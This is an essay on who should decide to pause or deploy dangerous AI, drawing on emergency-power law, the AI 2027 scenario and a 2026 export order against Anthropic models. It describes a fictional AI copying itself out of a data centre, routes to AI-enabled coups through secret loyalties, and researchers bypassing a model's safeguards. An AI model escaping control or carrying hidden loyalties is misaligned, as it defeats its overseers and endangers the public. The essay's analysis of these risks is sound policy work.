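Neither estimate shows how long the public needs, because people can discuss how much risk to accept years before anyone builds a system that poses it. If executives tell the public about a dangerous capability only in the week they have to decide what to do about it, they are responsible for much of the shortage of time.

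### Stopping in hours, starting in months

If an AI system is copying itself out of a company's data centre, someone has to stop it within hours or minutes. Agent-4, the fictional AI in the scenario AI 2027, thinks about fifty times as fast as a person, so a committee that argued for a weekend would give each copy the equivalent of 100 days to prepare. An engineer on duty should be able to shut the system down alone, since the company usually loses only some money and time if the shutdown was a mistake.

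Companies plan training runs months ahead, which leaves time to discuss whether to start them, and a system that doesn't exist yet can't escape in the meantime. Resuming work after a pause can usually wait too. A president may have ten minutes to decide on a nuclear launch that could kill millions of people, whereas the most urgent decision about a dangerous AI system is usually to turn it off.

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a large group. Cotra points out that software developers already need AI to find and fix security holes before attackers use them. If a hostile AI system were shutting down hospitals, a company might have to release a defensive system the same day. A small group could reasonably make that decision for a system that others had already tested, and a larger body could decide later whether to keep it running. But the emergency wouldn't justify starting to train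 a more powerful successor.

OpenBrain's committee faces a less urgent choice because DeepCent is two months behind. The committee could stop using Agent-4 for two weeks while Congress hears the evidence. This would shrink OpenBrain's lead by about a quarter, which is a real loss but small compared with the risk.

The people who decide also create part of the hurry. Executives choose when to train a system and how quickly to use it to build the next one, which weakens their case for deciding alone because time is short. A single company has some excuse, since its rivals might keep going if it slowed down, but governments could slow all of them together. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes a proposal from Kokotajlo's group to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal, with the United States and China verifying each other's slowdown.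 Development might then take about a decade instead of one year. Such a deal would be very hard to negotiate, but a government that never tries to get more time has a weaker excuse for not consulting anyone.

### Secret facts and public rules

Some AI secrets are worth keeping. A company that published its training methods could help reckless competitors catch up, and one that described an unrepaired weakness in its safeguards would help criminals. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Dennis Thompson (1999) distinguishes secrecy about the content of a decision from secrecy about the process for making it. The public can debate whether to allow a kind of secret even if they never learn the secret itself. For example, voters can approve of unmarked police cars without knowing where the cars are.

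Immanuel Kant offered a related test, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this test applies to the principle and not the action, so an action can pass even if it is kept secret. A government could announce that it keeps the details of dangerous weaknesses secret until companies repair them, and most people would probably agree. It would have much more trouble announcing that a few officials will choose how much danger everyone must accept and never reveal the limit.

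Much of the content of METR's investigation of Anthropic stayed secret, but METR was open about the process. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but that METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

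Readers still have to trust METR about the missing evidence, and they didn't choose METR. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. That would let elected representatives check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

The US government has kept secret its framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The White House finished the framework at the start of August 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would use it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined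 to produce the key documents. The letter of refusal, dated 30 October, became public in early November.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what the government held back:

| Records withheld | Length | Content or process? |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 pages | Mostly process, perhaps with some sensitive content |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 pages | Process |
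| 28 messages naming "trusted partners" with early access to a model | 46 pages | Mostly content |

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the messages. It says they draw on companies' confidential customer lists, and a list of everyone with early access to a powerful model would be useful to spies. The framework might also reveal which abilities the government is testing for, which a developer could use to avoid a review. But officials could black out those passages. They claim they can't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to believe about the rules for who decides and how a company can object. Governments also often keep legal advice private, but they can name the law that gives them a power without publishing the advice.

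Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big AI companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. The companies with the fiercest commercial rivalry therefore know the rules, but the public does not. People outside this circle can't answer any of the four questions about the framework, including who authorized it and which decisions it covers. The lines of authority have also become less clear. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department, to report to it informally.

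Even when there is a good reason to keep facts secret, it doesn't follow that only executives and a few officials should know them. Suppose 1,000 employees know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that someone leaks it is 63%. Telling 20 equally careful legislators raises this to 64%, or to 70% if each legislator is ten times as likely to leak as an employee. The proportional increase is larger if only ten people know the secret, since telling 20 equally careful legislators would then raise the chance of a leak from 1% to 3%. But when a large company uses a system throughout its research, more than ten people usually know its secrets. American presidents already brief eight congressional leaders on some of the most sensitive covert operations, so elected representatives can learn secrets without everyone else learning them.

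### When a small group keeps its power

A group that can act quickly and in private can use the same advantages to stay in charge. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 26 November 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If developers have only a 50% chance of solving alignment, the chance of such a takeover with aligned superintelligence is about 12%. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and nonplus gives wide ranges. It is useful mainly for comparing the ways a small group might take control.

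Presidents, prime ministers or dictators take part in more than half of the cases that make up this risk. The two most likely cases are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Cases that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. That share is low mainly because the company's own government could see the company becoming too powerful and stop it.

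The danger from an autocracy gives democracies a reason to hurry. But an elected leader and an AI company also pose a danger, so there is reason to distrust bodies like OpenBrain's committee, which brings company leaders and the President together. The committee has 10 to 20 members in the slowdown ending, fewer than the 25 in the estimate. Such a partnership also weakens the main protection against a company seizing power, because the government that should be restraining the company is helping to run it.

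*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could use AI to take over. Leaders could replace staff who might refuse orders with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Secrecy makes exclusive access easier to keep and hidden loyalties harder for outsiders to find. The paper recommends setting rules for legitimate use, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several groups the means to prevent a coup.

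Hamilton would have disliked the committee's size. He thought the decemvirs, ten men who once held power in Rome, were more dangerous together than any one of them would have been alone. A skilful leader can unite a group that small, and its members can pool their influence. When something goes wrong, each can also claim that the others overruled him, so the public doesn't know whom to blame. Hamilton preferred a single president whom the public could watch and remove, alongside a legislature too large to conspire easily.

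## Emergency powers as a precedent

Most constitutions give officials extra powers in a crisis. A government can close schools during an epidemic or take over factories in a war, and people tolerate this largely because they expect the powers to end. Someone who wants a small group to make decisions about dangerous AI could cite this precedent, since the group would hold only temporary powers of a kind that republics have granted before.

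Emergency powers usually work in four steps. Somebody declares an emergency, and an official gains extra powers. Those powers end at a deadline or when the danger passes. Afterwards, a legislature, a court or the voters review what the official did. Theories of emergency power differ mainly over who controls each step.

### Dictators, lawbreakers and supermajorities

In a crisis, the early Roman Republic usually appointed a dictator, which was then a legal office, rather than decemvirs like those Hamilton feared. At the Senate's request, one of the two consuls, who headed the government for a year, named the dictator. He had a single task, such as winning a particular war, and had to step down when he finished it or after six months at the latest. By tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm, defeated an invading army and resigned after 16 days. The system worked as long as generals respected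 it. In 82 BC Sulla, who had captured Rome with his own army, became dictator with no time limit and a commission to rewrite the constitution.

John Locke thought no law could foresee every crisis, so in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he gives rulers a "prerogative" to act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against it. For example, an official may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The people judge afterwards whether the ruler used this power for their good. If the ruler disagrees with them, Locke admits, there is "no judge on earth" to settle the matter, and the people may have to resist.

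The legal scholar Oren Gross turned this into a procedure in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). An official who breaks the law in an extreme crisis must say so openly, and the public then decides whether to ratify the act. It can ratify the act by passing a law that protects the official from prosecution or by re-electing him, or reject it by putting him on trial. Gross wants officials to be unsure whether the public will ratify what they did, so that they break the law only when they think it is worth the personal risk. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861. He enlarged the army without authority from Congress, told Congress that he had acted "whether strictly legal or not", and got its approval that August.

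Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, prefers to keep emergency powers within the law and make them steadily harder to extend. Under the "supermajoritarian escalator" in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), a president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for any others.

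In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied how democracies had used emergency powers. Hitler's government had used the emergency article of Germany's constitution to suspend civil liberties in 1933 and never restored them, but Rossiter still thought that democracies could not survive some crises without emergency powers. He set 11 conditions for their use. Under his conditions, the people who will hold the powers should not decide when to begin or end their use, and nobody should begin using them without arranging for that use to end. Officials should follow legal requirements and remain responsible for what they do. The measures should not be permanent, and the country should afterwards return as fully as possible to its earlier form of government.

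Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, consider conditions like these mostly wishful thinking. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislators and judges defer to a president in a crisis because they know too little and move too slowly to restrain him. They think politics restrains him better than law does, because he needs people to vote for him and believe him.

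The Supreme Court has sometimes done better than this. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Court ruled within eight weeks that he had no authority to do so. Posner and Vermeule can reply that Truman was unpopular and that losing some steel was not a crisis on the scale of the September 11 attacks. But their own alternative, relying on elections to restrain officials, is a weak safeguard for AI decisions. Voters can't punish a decision that officials keep secret, and the next election may come too late to undo it.

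### Emergencies that do not end

In 1973 a Senate committee found that a banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt had declared forty years earlier was still in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, a president who declares an emergency can use special powers in many other statutes. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must consider every six months whether to end it. Originally, simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's agreement.

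The Supreme Court made that last check unworkable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the emergencies act to comply, so the president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency he declared, and overriding the veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

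For more than forty years, neither chamber of Congress voted on ending an emergency. In 2019 both voted to end the one that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden already planned to end it a month later.

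About 50 US national emergencies were in force in 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have kept using the emergency to impose sanctions on Iran.

Ackerman's escalator requires supporters of an emergency to win votes to extend it, while the act requires opponents to win votes to end it. Six months into an emergency, 21 of the 100 senators could end it under Ackerman's rule by refusing to extend it. Under the act, 34 senators can keep it going for as long as the president wants.

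Export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, show how routine an emergency can become. The main statute lapsed in 2001, so President George W. Bush declared an emergency. He and his successors renewed it every year until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, though for much of that time the only emergency was that Congress had not passed a law. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, explained that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act provided the legal authority for the controls during such lapses.

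Trump used the same emergency statute to impose tariffs in 2025, arguing that the emergencies he had declared over drug trafficking and trade deficits allowed him to tax imports. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The statute lets a president "regulate" importation, which the Court held does not include imposing tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and two other conservative justices and the three liberals joined it (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

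The ruling is good evidence that courts don't always defer to a president who declares an emergency. But it limited only what he could do under an emergency, not his power to declare one. He had also declared an emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. After the ruling he dropped those tariffs but kept the emergency, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The decision was also slow. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings, so the government kept collecting the money for about a year after the first tariffs began. A government can refund a tariff, but a court that rules a year after a branch point may be too late to correct anything.

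### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government first used comparable powers against an AI model in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, from using either model without a government licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls them a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

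Nobody had declared an emergency. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. The letter cited the permanent export statute of 2018, which allows "interim controls" on emerging technology, and a regulation on military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice, because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered every foreigner.

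It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but not the model's weights, and the department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal basis at least plausible, especially for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

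The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the result as a working cyberweapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including some of its competitors', and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one weakness. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but it named the models it had tested, while the government published no evidence.

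Some observers doubted that the safeguards were the real reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a theory that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Another theory is that the order was part of the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The public could not rule out either theory.

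Hardly anyone outside the department reviewed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent the department twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked what evidence it had, whether it had followed the statute's procedure for public notice, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored?"

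On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once the models came back, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls*, so no judge ruled on the order. The case might have been difficult anyway. The U.S. Code exempts decisions under the 2018 statute from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, though a company can still argue that an official exceeded the statute or violated the constitution. When export controls depended on emergency powers, the D.C. Circuit could apply the ordinary law on judicial review, and the department did not object. In this respect, the permanent statute protects companies less than the emergency one did.

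Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the order would apply "until further notice". After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, citing "significant progress" (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models, a team for joint research and computing power for testing.

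Measured against Rossiter's conditions, the order does badly:

| Rossiter's condition | The order of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone else decides when the power begins | The Commerce Department decided for itself |
| Officials arrange in advance for it to end | It applied "until further notice" |
| Officials follow legal requirements | Lawyers disagree |
| Officials remain responsible for what they do | House members asked questions, but no court ruled |
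| Someone else decides when it ends | The Commerce Department decided for itself |
| The measures have no permanent effect | The models returned, but the government kept its influence over releases |

Conner's October article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, concerns the last of these conditions. Conner considers the government's unpublished review framework to be effectively a licensing system, and also asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

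Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces how this licensing came about. The executive order of 2 June asked companies for early access and stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July it received what Axios called a "green light" for a full release. Conner thinks these steps together amount to a licence, although none does on its own. Kessler's testimony supports this view. When asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

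Before the Commerce Department's order, another article in Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt at compulsory licensing that lacked a plausible basis in statute. That may be right about how a court would rule, but a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has little reason to sue, and OpenAI complied with a request it could have contested.

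The order may still have been a reasonable precaution. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same, and Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. A legislature that wants officials to have this power can grant it in advance, with limits.

### Pausing and deploying

An emergency power should be temporary, and it should let the existing order survive the crisis. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished in *Dictatorship* (1921) between a dictator who suspends parts of a constitution to save it and one who uses his power to create a new constitution. Cincinnatus was the first kind and Sulla the second. Cincinnatus could return his power because Rome's government was still in place.

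A temporary pause in AI development fits this pattern fairly well. It keeps the world roughly as it was, and the legislature, courts and voters keep all their powers to review it. The June order returned the public to the models it had been using on 8 June. If the order was a mistake, the harm was that Anthropic's customers went 19 days without two models, and the department could correct it with another letter.

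Deploying an AI system that could transform the world would create a new situation, and leaders might never reach a point where the crisis is over and they give back their emergency powers. The reviews that make emergency powers tolerable would also stop working. Ackerman's proposal can let the legislature vote after the president acts because legislators can still close a detention camp. A vote can't stop an AI system that has escaped human control, so the supermajority would have to vote before the launch. Gross's procedure needs a public that is alive and able to judge for itself, and there is no such public in either ending of *AI 2027*.

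A defender of deployment could object that emergency measures often have permanent effects. Locke's official can't restore the innocent man's house he tore down to stop a fire, and Lincoln used his war powers to free millions of enslaved people, which nobody should have wanted to reverse. But the town can still compensate the owner and punish a reckless official. Lincoln doubted that a wartime proclamation would hold in peacetime, so he pressed for the Thirteenth Amendment, which needed two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states, though some Southern states ratified it under heavy pressure. He used an emergency power to begin a permanent change, then sought much broader approval to complete it. A transformative AI system may not leave time to seek that approval.

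Some AI deployments fit the precedent of emergency powers. For example, releasing a tested defensive system during an AI attack on hospitals would aim to restore normal life, and officials could withdraw the system afterwards.

The National Emergencies Act shows how easily temporary measures become permanent, and a pause that officials renewed every year for decades would also change the course of history. Ackerman's escalator would prevent this, but it assumes that the country returns to safety when an emergency ends. When a pause on a dangerous system ends, companies may start using the system. With an 80% rule, 21 senators could end the pause while the danger was as great as ever, so a minority would decide the branch point.

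A better arrangement would limit how long the officials could act alone. They could stop a company for a few weeks, and then an ordinary majority of the legislature would decide whether to continue the pause. If the danger is likely to last for decades, it is no longer an emergency in Rossiter's sense, and ordinary legislation should set the rules for it.

The precedent is also weaker across borders. Emergency powers come from one country's constitution, but the June order cut off users everywhere, including foreigners who had no part in the decision. They lost access to a product they had no right to demand from an American company, but an emergency decision to launch a dangerous system could kill them, and no country's constitution can authorise that.

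### Executives without emergency powers

Constitutions and statutes give emergency powers to public offices, and no law lets a chief executive declare an emergency and take on extra authority over other people. The nearest thing is the defence of necessity, which in English and American law can protect a private person who destroys a neighbour's property to stop a fire. Executives don't need that defence to shut down their own company's dangerous system, and they could hardly use it to justify launching one, because courts are reluctant to excuse people who helped cause the danger they claim to be averting.

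Gross's model doesn't help executives either, although it best suits people who act first and explain later. In it, an official breaks a law, admits it and waits for the public's verdict. But releasing a dangerous AI system may break no law, so an executive might have no offence to confess, and the public couldn't respond through a trial or pardon.

In the story, OpenBrain's committee includes officials who could ask for emergency powers. The White House instead amends a contract, so it doesn't have to declare an emergency, name the powers it needs, or renew them after a year. The American record shows that these requirements are weak limits, but the committee isn't bound even by them.

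## Authority granted by legislatures in advance

A legislature can pass a law in advance that lets an official act quickly to stop a dangerous AI system, under triggers and limits set in the law. With such a pre-authorization, the official doesn't have to declare an emergency or stretch an export statute as the Commerce Department did in June.

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of that type. The FAA could act without waiting for Congress to meet because Congress had given the regulator power to issue emergency orders in 1958.

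Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Pre-authorization lets a legislature deliberate slowly and an official act quickly. Legislators can debate a rule in public for a year, and voters can punish them for the result, while the official who applies the rule needs only an afternoon. This falls well short of everyone's consent, but the authority comes from people whom voters chose and can replace, which is not true of OpenBrain's committee or a corporate trust.

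The weakness of granting authority in advance is that a legislature authorizes only what it has decided. If it tells an official to do whatever is necessary, it has chosen a person and left the decision to them.

### Two laws about war

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. The law let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines" had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured those who did. Congress thought it was being careful, having refused the White House's request for power to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression.

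The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, had no end date or geographical limit, and it left the president to determine who the enemy was. Government lawyers soon read it as covering "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that is not in the text. Presidents used it against al-Shabaab in Somalia, which formed several years after the attacks, and from 2014 against Islamic State, which al-Qaeda had publicly disowned. By 2018 the Congressional Research Service had counted 19 countries in which presidents had relied on it. In December 2025 Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq but left the 2001 authorization in force.

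Defenders of this reading can point out that Congress funded the campaigns and used the words "associated forces" itself in a detention law passed ten years after the attacks. This is some evidence that Congress approved, but it is limited because a president can veto a repeal, so a simple majority might not have been enough to withdraw the power.

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, sets a time limit, unlike the 2001 law. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to leave safely, unless Congress has authorized the operation.

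Presidents have found several ways around the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and his lawyers argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it. Members of Congress sued, but the courts held that they lacked standing. Barack Obama's campaign in Libya lasted more than seven months in 2011. His lawyers argued that it did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces were not exchanging fire with the enemy. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. The limit has never forced an operation to stop, though it may have kept some short because presidents prefer to avoid the argument.

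The 2001 law failed mainly because of its trigger, and the 1973 law mainly because of its time limit. When a time limit on a war expires, somebody has to make the president stop, and nobody can. A time limit should work better for an order to halt an AI system, because the company can switch its machines back on when the order expires, and it has the standing and the money to sue if an official objects. The company may hesitate if it needs the government's goodwill, as OpenAI seems to have done in June.

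### Choices for whoever drafts the law

The hardest part to write is the trigger, the condition that activates the authority. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency leads the process of choosing which models the government examines. Newsday (2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who fears that the order's vague criteria would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting with. A precise trigger, such as the amount of computing power used for training, is easy for officials to check, but it can miss a small model that is dangerous or cover a large one that is harmless.

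Drafters can combine the two. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft also presumes that anyone who breaks its limits on development without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only that the limits were broken.

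If the trigger depends on safety tests, the law must state how many tests a model has to fail. Suppose five companies each test one model every month, which makes 60 rounds of tests a year. Each test catches a real fault 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent.

| Rule for ordering a halt | Mistaken halts a year | Real faults missed in one round |
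|---|---|---|
| The model fails a single test | 6 | 20% |
| It fails both of two tests | 0.6 | 36% |
| It fails at least two of three | 1.7 | 10% |
| It fails any one of three | 16 | 1% |

The two-out-of-three rule looks like a sensible compromise, though real tests probably miss some of the same dangerous systems, which would make every rule with several tests less reliable than the table suggests. Legislators can choose a row without understanding the tests. They have to decide how many needless halts they would accept to catch one more dangerous system, which is the sort of question they are elected to decide.

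The law must also state what the official may do. The power to stop or delay a system is easy to authorize. The power to allow a system that might kill people is far more dangerous to grant in advance, because members would be voting before anyone had seen the system. A legislature could reasonably let an official block a system alone but require its own vote to approve one.

A law that says an official "may" act also lets the official choose not to. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA had the same emergency power it would use in 2024, but it let the model keep flying until a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed another 157. It grounded the model three days after that crash, when China and the European Union had already done so. If a legislature wants certain events to always trigger a halt, the law should say that the official "must" order one.

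The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which a government centre would test every advanced model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The framework would therefore restrain companies only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to test their models on time.

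Renewal is harder in the United States than in parliamentary systems. Since the *Chadha* ruling, Congress can extend a halt only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations, but these lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them, and ministers cannot veto the Houses' decision. The regulations expire after 30 days in any case.

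The official should publish the order and its reasons at once, and show the secret evidence to a few elected legislators. Courts should be able to review the order quickly while it stays in force.

Compensation affects whether companies report trouble. When British officials cull a flock to control bird flu, they pay the farmer for the healthy birds but not for the sick ones, so a farmer who calls early loses less. An AI law could likewise pay a company's direct costs from a halt if the company reported promptly and the model turned out to be sound. Paying for lost profits would be a mistake, since the bill could be so large that no official would dare order a halt.

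American courts also limit what Congress can delegate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes on this ground only in 1935, and it rejected a challenge to a telephone subsidy in 2025, so a law with a stated trigger would probably survive. The major questions doctrine is a bigger problem for officials who rely on old laws. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court has demanded clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine in the 2026 tariff case. A statute that plainly gives an agency power to stop the training of AI models would meet that demand, but a statute about something else might not, even if an agency could find a way to read it as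 granting that power.

### What legislatures have authorized so far

Most of the American arrangements of 2026 come from the president or the companies. The June executive order calls for classified tests to identify "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for early access, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An executive order is a president's instruction to his own officials. Congress did not vote on this one, and the next president can cancel it.

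On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The auditors' reports go to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives them (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). A board that ignored a bad report would therefore break only a promise to the president.

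The founders of the companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI hope to launch it by early 2027 but have not decided what enforcement powers it will have (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They first wanted federal oversight, but the draft order to establish it stalled inside the administration. Under a 1938 statute, a broker who defies the financial body they are copying can lose the right to trade, whereas an AI company that defied the new authority could presumably leave it. Austin writes of the accord and the administration's threats that "none of this reflects a legislative choice", and this is equally true of the standards body.

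Amodei's November plan, which would give Congress a choice to make, lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace development as a whole. Testing and auditing is the most far-reaching. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would let the government block a training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. To pace development, Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, matched with safety requirements, over a cap on computing power. Parekh thinks these powers together come close to "a license to train".

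The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes as a sign of commercial pressure on AI companies. The gap is a decent argument for legislation, since a company will accept a longer wait more readily if its rivals have to wait too. Amodei also wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter, and would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits the same day, but Parekh notes that it gives the government no role in enforcing them.

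Congress has passed nothing of this kind. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The three bills that Amodei supports by name deal with chip exports. The White House has published a legislative framework, which Congress has not enacted (White House, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders want a bill (Stanton, 2026). A bill would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber.

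The European Union has granted the most authority of this kind. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. But the act doesn't cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably couldn't stop a company from training a model like Agent-4 or using it only for its own research.

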